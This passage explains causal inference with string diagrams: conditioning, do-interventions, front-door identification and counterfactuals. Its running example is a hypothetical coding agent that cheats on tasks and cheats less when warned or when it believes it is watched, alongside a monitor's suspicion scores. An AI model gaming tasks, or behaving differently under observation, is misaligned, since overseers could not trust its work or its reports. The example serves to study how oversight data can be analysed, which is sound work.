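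Conditioning has an explicit formula for Gaussians. Let the observed quantity have mean s₁ and covariance C₁, let the unknown one have mean s₂ and covariance C₄, and let C₂ and C₃ be the covariances between them. After observing b, the unknown quantity has mean s₂ + C₃C₁°(b − s₁) and covariance C₄ − C₃C₁°C₂, where C₁° is the Moore–Penrose inverse of C₁. This inverse exists for every real matrix and equals the ordinary inverse when there is one. For example, let X have mean 0 and variance 1, and let Y be 2X plus noise of variance 1. Then Y has variance 5 and its covariance with X is 2, so after observing y, X has mean 0.4y and variance 0.2.

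If the observed quantity has variance zero, C₁° is zero and the same formula returns the original distribution of the unknown quantity, even for an observation that the model rules out. This result is an implicit choice, and Comfort and Lemay describe all the other valid ones. They also extend the construction to complex and quaternionic Gaussian distributions.

Continuous observations also break the method of caps. Suppose the monitor outputs a continuous suspicion score of 0.73. Comparators exist on standard Borel spaces and obey the usual equations, but the probability that a continuous score equals exactly 0.73 is zero, so the cap leaves no weight for the normalisation box to rescale. The method also assumes that caps are *cancellative*, meaning that two maps are equal if they agree once a cap has turned one of their outputs into an input. This holds for finite sets, because capping preserves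 every entry of the table. It fails for continuous scores, because a uniform distribution and a bell curve both give zero at every point, so their capped versions agree although the distributions differ.

Densities still provide a conditional. If the density of scores at 0.73 is 2 for bad runs and 0.1 for good ones, the probability of misbehaviour is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.099) ≈ 0.168. The defining equation alone does not determine this number, since changing the conditional at one score affects only an event of probability zero, but continuous densities give a natural choice. For finite sets, taking the smallest conditional gave a unique choice, but a smallest one may not exist here. *Order in Partial Markov Categories* gives the uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 1 as a counterexample. A conditional can be set to zero at any single point and still satisfy the equation, so the smallest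 one would have to be zero everywhere, which violates the equation.

*Partial Markov Categories* replaces comparators with *exact observations*. For each fixed value x, it adds a box that observes x. The main rule is that after observing x on one copy of a wire, one may replace the other copy with the constant x. This is enough for observing a score of 0.73, because the overseer compares a random quantity only with a known value. Any diagram with such observations reduces to a weight for the evidence and an ordinary channel, computable from the conditionals of the original Markov category.

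## Interventions as changes to a diagram

In a string diagram, a single box determines whether the agent gets a warning on a given run (W). An operator may decide to warn the agent on every run. The *do-intervention* do(W = warned) represents this by replacing that box with one that always outputs "warned" and leaving all the other boxes unchanged. Jacobs, Kissinger and Zanasi (2018) made this operation precise for string diagrams in *Causal Inference by String Diagram Surgery*.

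### Warning mostly on hard tasks

Suppose the operator stops tossing a coin and adopts a policy of warning 80% of runs on hard tasks and 20% of runs on easy ones. Half the tasks are still hard, and the agent cheats at the same rates as before: 90% on hard tasks and 30% on easy ones without a warning, and 80% and 20% with one. The left-hand diagram shows this arrangement, and the right-hand one shows the result of do(W = warned):

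```
 W         C               W         C
 |         |               |         |
 |     [ cheat ]           |     [ cheat ]
 |      |     |            |      |     |
 +--o---+     |            +--o---+     |
    |         |     =>        |         |
[policy]      |           [warned]      |
    |         |                         |
    +----o----+                         |
         |                              |
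      [task]                         [task]
```

The *policy* box is gone, so the copy of the difficulty that used to enter it now goes to a discard, and the lower dot disappears too.

Conditioning on W = warned leaves the left-hand diagram intact and attaches evidence to the W wire. That evidence also bears on difficulty, because the policy favours hard tasks. Surgery cuts this route. The two formulas differ only in their last factor:

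P(C | w) = Σ<sub>D</sub> P(C | w, D) · P(D | w)

P(C | do(w)) = Σ<sub>D</sub> P(C | w, D) · P(D)

In the log, 80% of warned runs are on hard tasks, so the share of warned runs that cheat is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If the operator warns every run, half of the warned runs are on hard tasks, so the share that cheat is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5.

| | Cheating in the log | Cheating after the intervention |
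|---|---|---|
| Warned | 68% | 50% |
| Unwarned | 42% | 60% |

Warnings reduce cheating by 10 percentage points, but an analyst who simply compared the raw cheating rates in the log would conclude that they increase it by 26.

The same method works in a model of any size. The distribution after an intervention is the product of the probabilities from all the remaining boxes, with the fixed values inserted wherever they are inputs. Yin and Zhang note that this formula, the *truncated factorisation*, can serve as the defining axiom of a causal model with probabilities.

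### Why surgery needs the diagram

Jacobs, Kissinger and Zanasi define surgery as an operation on diagrams. It replaces one named box wherever it occurs, leaves the rest unchanged, and has no further effect if repeated. The interpretation assigns numbers to the diagram only afterwards.

The order of the boxes matters because a joint distribution does not determine what an intervention will do. The log from the coin-toss runs fits both a sensible diagram, in which the warning influences the agent's conduct, and an absurd one, in which the conduct determines the warning. Under do(W = warned), the chance of cheating is 50% in the sensible diagram. In the absurd one it stays at the overall rate of 55%, because surgery removes a box that comes after the conduct.

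The 2018 paper replaces the removed box with a uniform distribution, as in a randomised trial. Lorenz and Tull show by redrawing the diagram that such a *cut*, followed by conditioning on W = w, gives the same result as do(W = w). The operator's original coin toss made such a cut in practice, so conditioning and intervening gave the same result in that log.

### A hidden common cause

With the difficulty of each task on record, the operator can work out the 50% and 60% from the log. Now suppose nobody recorded it. What remains is that half the runs carried a warning, and that the agent cheated in 68% of those and 42% of the others. At least three models fit:

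| Model | If warned | If unwarned |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty influences both warnings and cheating, as above | 50% | 60% |
| A hidden cause fully determines the warning and influences cheating, and the warning has no effect | 55% | 55% |
| No common cause | 68% | 42% |

The log does not even settle whether warnings help or harm.

Jacobs, Kissinger and Zanasi illustrate the problem with a dispute adapted from Pearl. A scientist observes that 30% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers get cancer, and concludes that smoking causes cancer. A tobacco company replies that some hidden factor, such as a genetic condition, may cause both the smoking and the cancer. A trial that made randomly chosen people smoke would settle the matter, but no ethics board would approve it. The scientist therefore measures a third variable, the tar in people's lungs.

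### Smoking, tar and cancer

Jacobs, Széles and Stein reworked the example in 2025 with the following joint distribution, which is illustrative and not medical data:

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoker, tar | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Smoker, no tar | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Non-smoker, tar | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Non-smoker, no tar | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Total | 0.37 | 0.63 | 1 |

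Here 0.25 / 0.37 = 67.6% of smokers have cancer, compared with 0.12 / 0.63 = 19.0% of non-smokers. The scientist assumes that the data arose in this way:

```
  S       T         C
  |       |         |
  |       |     [ cancer ]
  |       |      |      |
  |       +--o---+      |
  |          |          |
  |        [tar]        |
  |          |          |
  +-----o----+          |
        |               |
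     [smoke]            |
        |               |
        +-------o-------+
                |
             [genes]
```

Two wires are missing on purpose. Genes have no direct influence on tar, and smoking influences cancer only through tar. Removing the *smoke* box and leaving its output wire open as an input gives the channel the scientist wants:

```
        C
        |
    [ cancer ]
     |      |
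   [tar]    |
     |      |
     S   [genes]
```

The *tar* box is easy to obtain from the data because it is the conditional of tar given smoking. The other two boxes are harder because nobody has observed the genes. The scientist needs the combined effect of these two boxes, which is the chance of cancer at a given level of tar for someone with randomly drawn genes.

Jacobs, Széles and Stein get this by adding steps to the diagram. They draw genes at random, pass them through the *smoke* box to get a smoking habit, and then use the box's Bayesian inverse to draw new genes given that habit. The new genes have the same distribution as the old ones, so the added steps don't change the result. But the inverse followed by the *cancer* box is a channel from smoking and tar to cancer, which the data do provide. Getting this channel from the data relies on there being no wire from genes to tar,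 so once we know whether someone smokes, their tar gives no further information about their genes.

The resulting formula contains only observed quantities:

P(c | do(s)) = Σ<sub>t</sub> P(t | s) · Σ<sub>s′</sub> P(s′) · P(c | s′, t)

Smoking appears in two roles. The value s is the one the intervention imposes, and s′ is the habit the person would have had anyway, which matters only as a clue to their genes. The calculation has four steps:

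1. Find how often each group has tar. It is 0.22 / 0.37 = 0.595 for smokers and 0.03 / 0.63 = 0.048 for non-smokers.
2. Find the cancer rate in each row of the table. With tar, it is 0.909 for smokers and 0.667 for non-smokers. Without tar, it is 0.333 and 0.167.
3. Average these rates over the whole population, 37% of whom smoke. This gives 0.37 × 0.909 + 0.63 × 0.667 = 0.756 with tar and 0.37 × 0.333 + 0.63 × 0.167 = 0.228 without.
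4. Weight the two averages by the chance of tar. If everyone smoked, the cancer rate would be 0.595 × 0.756 + 0.405 × 0.228 = 0.542. If nobody smoked, it would be 0.048 × 0.756 + 0.952 × 0.228 = 0.253.

Smoking thus raises the cancer rate by 29 percentage points. In the data, the rates for smokers and non-smokers differ by 49 points, and the hidden common cause accounts for the other 20. Other tables with an equally strong raw correlation can lead to the conclusion that smoking has no effect, or even that it protects against cancer.

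The 2018 paper reached the same figures differently. It removes the *tar* box from the diagram, leaving a diagram with a hole, called a *comb*. The comb first outputs whether a person smokes, then takes in a level of tar, and finally outputs whether the person has cancer. If the joint distribution contains no zeros, there is exactly one way to split it into a tar channel and a comb. The entries of the comb are P(s) · P(c | s, t), which are the products in step 3. Reinserting the *tar* box with a new input in place of the comb's smoking output gives the effect of the intervention. Plugging a box into a hole requires bending wires both up and down, which moves the calculation from the category of channels to a larger one. The 2025 version uses the normalisation box and its removal rule instead of plugging boxes into holes.

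### When tar is a copy of smoking

One might try to apply the method to any cause and effect by inventing a mediator. For example, if "tar" is a second name for smoking, the *tar* box is a bare wire and all the assumptions about missing wires hold trivially.

Step 2 now fails because it requires the cancer rate among non-smokers with tar. There are no such people, so the calculation divides 0 by 0. Jacobs, Széles and Stein trace the failure to the removal rule, which requires the channel for tar to have full support. A bare wire doesn't have full support because it gives probability zero to every output except its own input.

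No cleverer method could succeed, because different models fit the same data. Suppose, as before, that 37% of people smoke, and that 67.6% of smokers and 19.0% of non-smokers have cancer. If genes are irrelevant to cancer, making everyone smoke would produce a cancer rate of 67.6%. But if a single gene makes all its carriers smoke and also raises their risk of cancer, while smoking itself is harmless, the cancer rate would stay at 37% however many people smoked.

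A mediator that is nearly a copy also causes problems. In the original table, non-smokers with tar are only 3% of the population, yet their cancer rate has a weight of 0.63 in step 3. In a survey of 1,000 people, that rate would be estimated from about 30 people.

The formula also depends on which wires are missing from the diagram. If smoking could cause cancer by a route other than tar, the formula would generally give a wrong answer. The data cannot rule out such a route, since any table that fits the scientist's diagram also fits a diagram with an extra wire. An operator who wanted to use the agent's written plan as a mediator between warnings and cheating would have to argue that warnings affect conduct only through the plan's contents, and that the unrecorded difficulty of a task does not directly influence the plan. The second claim seems unlikely.

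### Which effects are identifiable

An effect is *identifiable* if it is the same in every model that fits the assumed diagram and the data. Jacobs, Kissinger and Zanasi prove a general condition for an intervention on one variable X. If the joint distribution has no zeros, the effect is identifiable when some part of the diagram contains all the boxes that take X as an input, and possibly others, and every wire between that part and the rest carries an observed variable. In the smoking diagram, that part is the *tar* box alone. In the diagram with unrecorded difficulty, it must include the *cheat* box, which the hidden difficulty wire connects to the *policy* box, so the condition fails.

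This condition covers the single-variable versions of two standard criteria. The *back-door criterion* justifies averaging over a recorded common cause, as in the calculation with known difficulty, and the *front-door criterion* justifies the calculation with tar. For models in which each hidden variable has no causes and exactly two observed effects, the condition also matches Jin Tian and Pearl's earlier condition that no chain of hidden common causes links X to one of its direct effects.

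### Changing a mechanism without fixing its output

Real interventions rarely set a variable to one value. Lorenz and Tull therefore define an intervention as any replacement of a model's boxes that keeps the same variables and creates no cycles. For example, an operator can make warnings depend on the previous run's flag. Making them depend on the same run's flag would create a cycle, because the flag depends on conduct, which depends on the warning.

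| Intervention | What happens to the box | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking | A distribution with no inputs replaces it | Warn 90% of runs at random |
| Local | It stays, and a new box modifies its output | A bug deletes one warning in ten |
| Wide local | It stays, and the new box also takes other variables as inputs | Always warn after a flagged run, and otherwise follow the policy |
| Rewiring | Two or more boxes exchange places | Two agents swap jobs |

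A do-intervention is a breaking intervention that sets a variable to a fixed value, and a cut is one that gives it a uniform distribution. As an example of a local intervention, suppose the policy is to warn mostly on hard tasks, and the bug in the table affects that policy. Warnings then reach 72% of runs on hard tasks and 18% on easy ones, and the overall rate of cheating rises from 55% to 55.5%. The operator can calculate this increase without fixing the value of any variable.

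Lorenz and Tull's example of a wide local intervention is a public health policy that gives people up to age 21 a 90% chance of not smoking and leaves everyone else's behaviour unchanged. This makes age a new input to smoking, which adds a wire to the diagram.

An intervention can also remove a box without replacing it. The wire that the box fed becomes an input, and the result is an *open causal model*. Opening the warning wire in the diagram that includes the policy gives back the two-row *cheat* table from the start of the running example, and P(C | do(W)) denotes this channel. Feeding in "warned" gives the do-intervention, and feeding in a fair coin gives the cut.

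Open models can be joined in sequence and in parallel like any other boxes. One company could model how its agent responds to warnings, another could model how its monitor responds to the agent's conduct, and a customer could connect the two, assuming that the models share no hidden causes. If difficult tasks make the agent more likely to misbehave and the monitor more likely to err, the diagram needs a wire from task difficulty into each model. Lorenz and Tull also allow several open models to share one input by copying it, and the diagrams for counterfactuals use this construction.

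### The do-calculus without probabilities

Pearl's *do-calculus* has three rules for rewriting expressions that contain interventions, usually to remove every "do". The first adds or removes an observation, the second exchanges an observation for an intervention, and the third adds or removes an intervention. Each rule applies if certain variables are d-separated in the causal graph with certain arrows deleted.

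Yin and Zhang ask how much of this depends on probability. They work in the causal theory of a graph, which contains diagrams but no numbers. Their main result is about splitting the effect of x on two outcomes into successive effects. In probabilistic notation, the question is when

P(y, z | do(x)) = P(y | do(x)) · P(z | do(x), do(y))

Ordinary probability theory gives the same equation with "y" in place of the final "do(y)". The split therefore works when observing y and setting y have the same implications for z. Yin and Zhang find a necessary and sufficient condition on the graph for this, which is the same as the condition in a special case of Pearl's rule for exchanging observations and interventions.

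The warnings provide a simple test, with no x, the warning as y and cheating as z. Under the coin toss, the product for a warned run that cheats is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, which matches the log. Under the policy, the product is still 0.25, but the logged value is 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34. The difficulty wire runs into both boxes, so no redrawing can separate the warning from its effect. The two sides could still agree for particular numbers, for example if the policy did not depend on difficulty.

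The other two rules have more straightforward counterparts in diagrams. Since the proofs use no numbers, the rules hold in every causal model of the graph, including deterministic models and models that record only which outcomes are possible. For models with probabilities, the rules yield a simpler version of the do-calculus. Yin and Zhang show that this version, together with the ordinary laws of probability, implies Pearl's full calculus.

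Other researchers had already proved the full calculus complete, meaning that it can derive a formula for every identifiable effect. Yin and Zhang's version is also complete when combined with probability theory, but no such theorem yet exists for surgery and combs. In their 2018 paper, Jacobs, Kissinger and Zanasi prove that their condition is sufficient and leave a full characterisation to future work. They expect the extension to interventions on several variables to be straightforward but do not carry it out. Tian and Pearl's condition is also necessary in the models they consider, but the 2018 paper has no diagrammatic proof of this. Lorenz and Tull extend the 2018 result to more general interventions, still for a special case of Tian and Pearl's condition. The 2025 calculation needs finite sets because caps cause problems for continuous variables. Identifying counterfactuals is a separate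 problem with its own algorithms.

### Surgery needs a named box

Warnings are an easy case because the operator controls them and everyone agrees on what adding one means. Overseers also ask about causes inside the agent, such as whether it would have cheated without the belief that nobody was watching. To write this as an intervention, we have to split the *cheat* box in two, with one box from the warning to the belief that someone is watching and another from that belief to conduct.

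The log does not determine how to fill in the new boxes. Suppose warnings assigned by coin toss reduce cheating from 60% to 50%, and unwarned agents never believe they are being watched. Perhaps every warned agent believes it is being watched, and the belief reduces cheating to 50%. Or perhaps only one in five believes this, and the belief reduces cheating among those agents to 10%, which gives the same overall rate for warned agents (0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5). An intervention that produced the belief directly in every agent would result in a cheating rate of 50% in the first model and 10% in the second.

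Measuring the belief would help, but someone would first have to find it. Researchers can replace parts of a neural network, down to single numbers in its calculations, and these interventions are well defined. But no part is labelled as a belief, and the belief may not correspond to any single part. Lorenz and Tull acknowledge that the causal framework takes its variables as given. They cite research on whether machine-learning systems can discover suitable variables from raw data, but consider it still unclear how this would work. The choice of variables also affects whether surgery is legitimate, because editing part of a real network may disturb mechanisms that the diagram treats as separate.

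## Counterfactuals as worlds that share their randomness

Suppose an engineer asks whether a run that cheated would still have cheated with a warning. The question is about that same run, with nothing changed except the warning. Nobody can go back and repeat the run this way, but a functional causal model can represent it by keeping the hidden number u and the function that determines the agent's conduct fixed while changing only the warning.

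### Parallel worlds

Lorenz and Tull separate the background variables of a functional causal model from its deterministic part. A *parallel worlds model* copies the background values and feeds them into several copies of the deterministic part, one for each world. Each world can have its own intervention, as long as the result is still deterministic. The worlds otherwise share the same functions and background values, so any difference between them comes from the interventions.

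A *counterfactual* adds facts to such a model. Every intervention must be a do-intervention. Usually one world has no intervention and represents what actually happened. In each world, we compare some outputs with known values, discard others and keep the ones we want to know about. We then draw a normalisation box around the whole diagram. The definition also requires a known fact in at least one world and an output of interest in a different one.

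For the run that cheated, the diagram looks like this:

```
                                C*
                                |
 ...............................|.......
 : (unwarned) (cheats)          |      :
 :     |          |             |      :
 :     |       [  f  ]       [  f  ]   :
 :     |       |     |       |     |   :
 :     +---o---+     |    [warned] |   :
 :         |         |             |   :
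 :       [coin]      +------o------+   :
 :                          |          :
 :                         [u]         :
 .......................................
```

Round brackets at the top of a wire mark a cap and contain the known value. The left half is the actual world, and C* is the agent's conduct in the world with a warning.

Textbooks usually compute counterfactuals in three steps, which von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, list as abduction, action and prediction. Each step has a place in the diagram:

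1. Abduction infers the background from the facts. The two caps and the normalisation box do this. In model A, where the agent cheats without a warning for u from 1 to 6, they leave those six numbers, all equally likely.
2. Action changes the mechanism. In the right half, a box that always outputs "warned" replaces the coin.
3. Prediction runs the changed model on the updated background. With a warning, the agent cheats for five of the six remaining numbers, so the answer is 5/6.

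The older way to draw this is a *twin network*, a causal graph of both worlds joined at their background variables. The graph shows which variables influence which, but it does not show that the two f boxes are the same function, and the updating is not part of the graph.

### Why the facts matter

If we discard the actual run's warning and conduct instead of comparing them with known values, the left half of the diagram disappears and u feeds only the right-hand f. The result is 50%, the ordinary effect of do(W = warned). The worlds are still correlated through u, but the correlation affects the result only when we condition on a fact about one of them.

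For this reason Lorenz and Tull object to paraphrasing a counterfactual as "what if I were to intervene?" An operator can answer that question by adding a warning to the next thousand runs and counting how many cheat, but no experiment can check what a past run would have done. Nor could anyone carry out the do-intervention inside a counterfactual, which plays the role of what the philosopher David Lewis called a "small miracle", a local break in the causal laws that changes one event and leaves the past as it was.

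The facts can be weaker than direct knowledge of what the agent did. Lorenz and Tull extend the definition to uncertain evidence and to interventions other than fixing a value. For instance, an overseer may know only that the monitor flagged an unwarned run. The monitor flags 80% of cheating runs and 10% of honest ones, so in model A the weights are as follows:

| Hidden number u | With a warning | Weight after the flag |
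|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | cheats | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 |
| 6 | honest | 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 |
| 7 to 10 | honest | 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 |

The probability of cheating with a warning is 0.40 / 0.52, or 77%, compared with 83% when the overseer knows that the run cheated.

### A patient who got no treatment

Jacobs and colleagues work through a medical example from a 2022 chapter by Bareinboim and colleagues, in which a patient got no treatment and died. The question is whether the patient would have survived with treatment.

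In this model, a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to the disease. With treatment, resistant patients survive and the others die. Without treatment, 70% of resistant patients and 30% of the others survive. Doctors decide on treatment by looking at symptoms, which depend on resistance, so 14% of resistant patients and 90% of the others go without treatment. If everyone got the treatment, 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would (0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.3).

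Survival with treatment depends only on resistance, so the counterfactual question becomes how likely an untreated patient is to be resistant, given what happened:

| | Untreated and died | Untreated and survived |
|---|---|---|
| Resistant | 0.25 × 0.14 × 0.3 = 0.0105 | 0.25 × 0.14 × 0.7 = 0.0245 |
| Not resistant | 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.4725 | 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.2025 |
| Chance of survival with treatment | 0.0105 / 0.483 = 1/46 | 0.0245 / 0.227 = 49/454 |

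The patient who died would have had a 2% chance with treatment, and one who survived would have had an 11% chance. For patients who were treated, the answer is what happened to them, because the two worlds are identical. Jacobs and colleagues use the removal rule for normalisation boxes to express all four cases as a single channel.

They read the 11% as a sign that the treatment does harm. That figure alone is weak evidence, because a patient who survived could not have done better. The two columns together are stronger evidence, because they show that treatment would have cut survival among all untreated patients from 32% to 5%.

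These answers are definite because the example gives the functions as well as the rates, while the engineer with a log of coding runs has only the rates.

### Three answers that fit the same log

The background behind the agent's conduct may be very complicated, but it affects the answer only through what the agent would do under each of the two instructions. There are four possible *response types*. The table gives the share of runs of each type in models A and B and in a third model, where conduct with a warning is independent of conduct without one.

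| Response type | Model A | Independent model | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats either way | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Cheats only without a warning | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Cheats only with a warning | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Honest either way | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Chance that the run would still have cheated | 5/6 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

In every column, the first two rows add up to 0.6, the cheating rate without a warning, and the first and third rows add up to 0.5, the rate with a warning.

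These sums also give the exact range of possible answers. Let a be the share of runs that cheat either way. The other three rows are then 0.6 − a, 0.5 − a and a − 0.1. None of them can be negative, so a lies between 0.1 and 0.5. The run that cheated belongs to one of the first two types, so the answer is a / 0.6, which can be anything from 1/6 to 5/6. For general cheating rates p without a warning and q with one, the bounds are

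max(0, p + q − 1) / p ≤ P(still cheats) ≤ min(p, q) / p

The stochastic diagram is the same for all three columns. Splitting the *cheat* box into f and u doesn't distinguish them, because the two-world diagram also has the same shape in all three and only the contents of its boxes differ. The engineer lacks a *coupling*, a joint distribution over conduct in the two worlds that agrees with the known rate in each.

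The same gap appears with continuous outcomes. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, imagines a trial that assigns each patient a random dose from 0 to 10. The average health score at dose t is 10 sin(πt/14), and individual scores vary around that average with variance 1. Alice received dose 4 and scored 5, which is 2.82 below the average for her dose. What would she have scored at dose 6, where the average is 9.75?

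- If patients keep their rank at every dose, it would have been 9.75 − 2.82 = 6.93.
- If the ranks reverse between these doses, it would have been 9.75 + 2.82 = 12.57.
- If a patient's scores at the two doses have a correlation of 0.61, the expected score is 8.04, with a standard deviation of 0.80.

All three assumptions fit the trial perfectly. De Lara regards the choice between them as arbitrary and untestable, and proposes models that specify the coupling separately from the rates, so that an analyst can change one without changing the other. A popular kind of model, in which the outcome is a function of the dose plus noise, always preserves ranks, so an analyst who uses it makes the choice without stating it.

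If we assume that a warning never causes the coding agent to cheat, the third row of the table becomes zero and we get 5/6. We could use the log to refute this assumption, for example if warned runs cheated more often than unwarned ones, but not to confirm it.

Better records can narrow the range without any such assumption. Suppose the log also includes the difficulty of each task, and the coin toss for warnings doesn't depend on difficulty. On hard tasks the agent cheats in 90% of unwarned runs and 80% of warned ones, so between 70% and 80% of runs would cheat with or without a warning. On easy tasks the rates are 30% and 20%, so the share is between 0 and 20%. Over all tasks the share is 35% to 50%, and dividing by 60% gives a range of 58% to 83% for the answer. This rules out both Model B and the independent model. If the engineer also knows that the run that cheated was on a hard task,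 the range is 78% to 89%.

### Which counterfactuals the data can answer

Some counterfactuals are identifiable, just as some effects of interventions are. Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl found an algorithm that determines which ones, and Lorenz and Tull translate its main ideas into two procedures on diagrams. The procedures assume that we know the causal graph, including where hidden common causes may lie, and the results of every possible do-intervention on the observed variables.

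The first procedure, *simplify-cf*, removes duplication between worlds:

1. Erase every box whose outputs all go to discards.
2. Where a copy dot sends a value to a cap with a known value, cut the other branches from the dot and put the known value on them.
3. Working from causes to effects, look for copies of a function that receive the same inputs in different worlds. Merge them into one and copy its output. If a cap is attached to that output, apply step 2 again.
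4. Where a background variable feeds only one function, combine the two into an ordinary stochastic box.

The second procedure, *id-cf*, tries to express the simplified diagram in terms of the data. It fails if some background variable still feeds two copies of a function, or if boxes joined by hidden common causes require the same variable to have two different values. Otherwise, it replaces each such group of boxes with a known interventional distribution and rescales the result.

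The procedure succeeds on a medical query with three worlds. Drug X affects symptom Y through an intermediate variable W, and drug D affects Y through another symptom, Z. A hidden factor influences both the dose of X and symptom Y. The patient actually took dose x′ of X and dose d of D. We know that symptom Z would be z if a doctor set the dose of D to d. We want to know how likely symptom Y would be at a different dose x of drug X.

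Since the patient took dose d anyway, all three worlds have the same value of D. The copies of the function for Z merge, and Z equals z everywhere. The functions for W and Y survive only in the world with dose x, so no background variable links two copies of a function. The hidden factor still links the actual dose x′ to symptom Y, but an experiment that sets W and Z reveals how these two are related. The answer is

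P(y<sub>x</sub> | x′, d, z<sub>d</sub>) = Σ<sub>w</sub> P(w | do(x)) · P(y, x′ | do(w, z)) / P(x′)

Here z<sub>d</sub> is the fact that Z would be z under dose d.

Without D and Z, this is the structure of the smoking example, where X is smoking, W is tar and Y is cancer. We can then ask what share of the people who smoke would have cancer if they had not smoked. The simplified diagram, inside its normalisation box, contains only ordinary stochastic boxes:

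```
           C
           |
       [ cancer ]
        |      |
      [tar]    |    (smoker)
        |      |       |
  [non-smoker] |    [smoke]
               |       |
               +---o---+
                   |
                [genes]
```

The formula becomes an average of the cancer rates for smokers with and without tar, weighted by how often non-smokers have tar. The table of smoking, tar and cancer gives 0.048 × 0.909 + 0.952 × 0.333 = 36%, compared with the actual cancer rate of 68% among smokers. This is a true counterfactual, with a fact in one world and a question about another, and we can answer it from the table without knowing the functions.

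The procedure fails on a simpler query with only two variables. Mary took no aspirin and woke up with a headache. Would she have had one if she had taken an aspirin? The function for headaches appears in both worlds with the same background variable but different inputs, "no aspirin" and "aspirin". Because the inputs differ, step 3 cannot merge the two copies, so the background variable still feeds both and *id-cf* fails. It also fails on the question about the coding agent, which has the same diagram. It succeeded on the question about smokers because that question used only the fact that they smoke. For a smoker known to have cancer, two copies of the cancer function would remain, and the procedure would fail.

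Lorenz and Tull prove that *id-cf* is sound, meaning that any formula it produces is correct. The proof is short because the procedure uses only the ordinary rules for redrawing diagrams. Completeness would mean that whenever the procedure fails, no formula exists. Lorenz and Tull rely on Shpitser and Pearl's proof of completeness for finite tables and leave the conditions for other categories to future work. We don't need the general theorem in the coding agent's case, because models A and B agree on all the data but disagree on the answer, which shows that no formula exists.

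Failures caused by hidden common causes may be fixable by observing those causes. Lorenz and Tull consider failures caused by background variables more fundamental, because some unobserved noise will always remain. In the coding example, for instance, recording task difficulty narrowed the range of answers but did not reduce it to a single value.

### The assumption of determinism

In a functional model, the run that cheated has one particular value of u, which determines whether it would still have cheated with a warning. A probability of 5/6 reflects only our ignorance of u. Lorenz and Tull acknowledge that the formalism relies on underlying determinism, and therefore on there being a correct functional model, even if nobody can find it.

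The statistician Philip Dawid has rejected this assumption since 2000. He considers counterfactuals of this kind metaphysical and wants causal analysis to be limited to the effects of interventions. In 2023, Dawid and Stephen Senn added that even if the universe is deterministic, we lack the information to predict such outcomes, so our predictions have to be probabilistic.

In *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2024), the philosopher Sander Beckers tries to find a position between Dawid and Pearl. Beckers considers a patient who was not treated and did not recover. A functional model must specify whether this patient would have recovered with treatment. Beckers's models allow a function to have several possible outputs, so both outcomes can remain open.

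*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (Beckers, 2025) argues that a suitable background variable may not exist even in a deterministic world. It requires every variable in a model to stand for something real and to be able to vary separately from the others. For example, suppose the most detailed possible description of a system has three states, 1, 2 and 3, each producing a different outcome, and a model records only whether the system is in state 1. If it isn't, the outcome is uncertain, and a background variable would need at least two values to tell state 2 from state 3. But since the background variable must be able to vary separately, it could also take either value in state 1, which would divide state 1 into two real possibilities. This contradicts the assumption that the description was already as detailed as possible.

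To the objection that the modeller should have recorded the full state, Beckers answers that nobody has a criterion for good variables that doesn't assume the conclusion. The argument depends on the existence of a most detailed description, and it does not show that the background of any particular AI system is unreal.

Beckers still gives counterfactuals a probability in such cases. From the actual outcome we learn how the mechanism responded to its actual inputs, but nothing about how it would have responded to others. In terms of response types, this means that the responses to different inputs are independent. Beckers proves that this agrees with a 2024 proposal by Sainyam Galhotra and Joseph Halpern. For the coding agent, the result is the middle column of the table, where the answer is 1/2. On this approach, the fact that the run cheated doesn't affect the answer, so the tempting figure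 of 50% is correct.

However, this holds only if the model is *causally complete*, meaning that it leaves out no cause of the agent's conduct. If we add task difficulty to the model, and responses are independent once we know the difficulty, the share of runs that cheat either way is the average of 0.9 × 0.8 on hard tasks and 0.3 × 0.2 on easy ones, which is 0.39. The answer then rises from 50% to 0.39 / 0.6 = 65%. Each further cause that the engineer discovers could change it again. Beckers accepts that completeness is hard to establish in general, but suggests that it is possible for computer programs, including AI systems, because people built them. In a language model, some of the remaining randomness comes from the sampler that picks each word, and an engineer can record that randomness.

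In some quantum cases, no hidden background is available to update. According to *Counterfactual quantum measurements* (2025), an earlier quantum version of Pearl's three steps gives only trivial answers when there is no classical noise, because evidence from the actual world becomes irrelevant.

The dispute over determinism does not affect the counterfactuals that *id-cf* can identify, because their answers are the same in every functional model that fits, including the one with independent responses. The dispute does matter for questions like the one about the run that cheated, where the answer depends on the choice of coupling.

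### Changing the background instead of the mechanism

In a deterministic model, an event could have been different only if a mechanism had worked differently or the background conditions had been different. Parallel worlds models change the mechanism, whereas *backtracking* counterfactuals change the background conditions. Von Kügelgen and colleagues gave a general definition of backtracking counterfactuals in functional causal models.

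The two readings can give different answers. Suppose the operator's software warns the agent on every hard task and on no easy one, and the agent cheats whenever u, a number between 0 and 1, is below the cheating rate for its situation. If the agent cheated on a run without a warning, the task was easy and u was below 0.3. With an intervention that adds a warning, the task is still easy and the agent cheats if u is below 0.2, which has probability 2/3 given that u is below 0.3. With backtracking, the software works as usual, so a warning could have appeared only if the task had been hard. On a hard task with a warning, the agent cheats whenever u is below 0.8, so if u stays the same, it would certainly have cheated.

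An engineer deciding whether warnings are worth adding needs the 2/3, because the backtracking answer mixes the effect of the warning with the effect of a harder task. Backtracking is more useful for diagnosis, such as asking what must have been different for the software to have issued a warning. Von Kügelgen and colleagues think the two kinds of counterfactual suit different tasks. They cite psychological experiments in which people tended to backtrack when asked about the causes of an imagined event, but mostly did not when asked about its effects.

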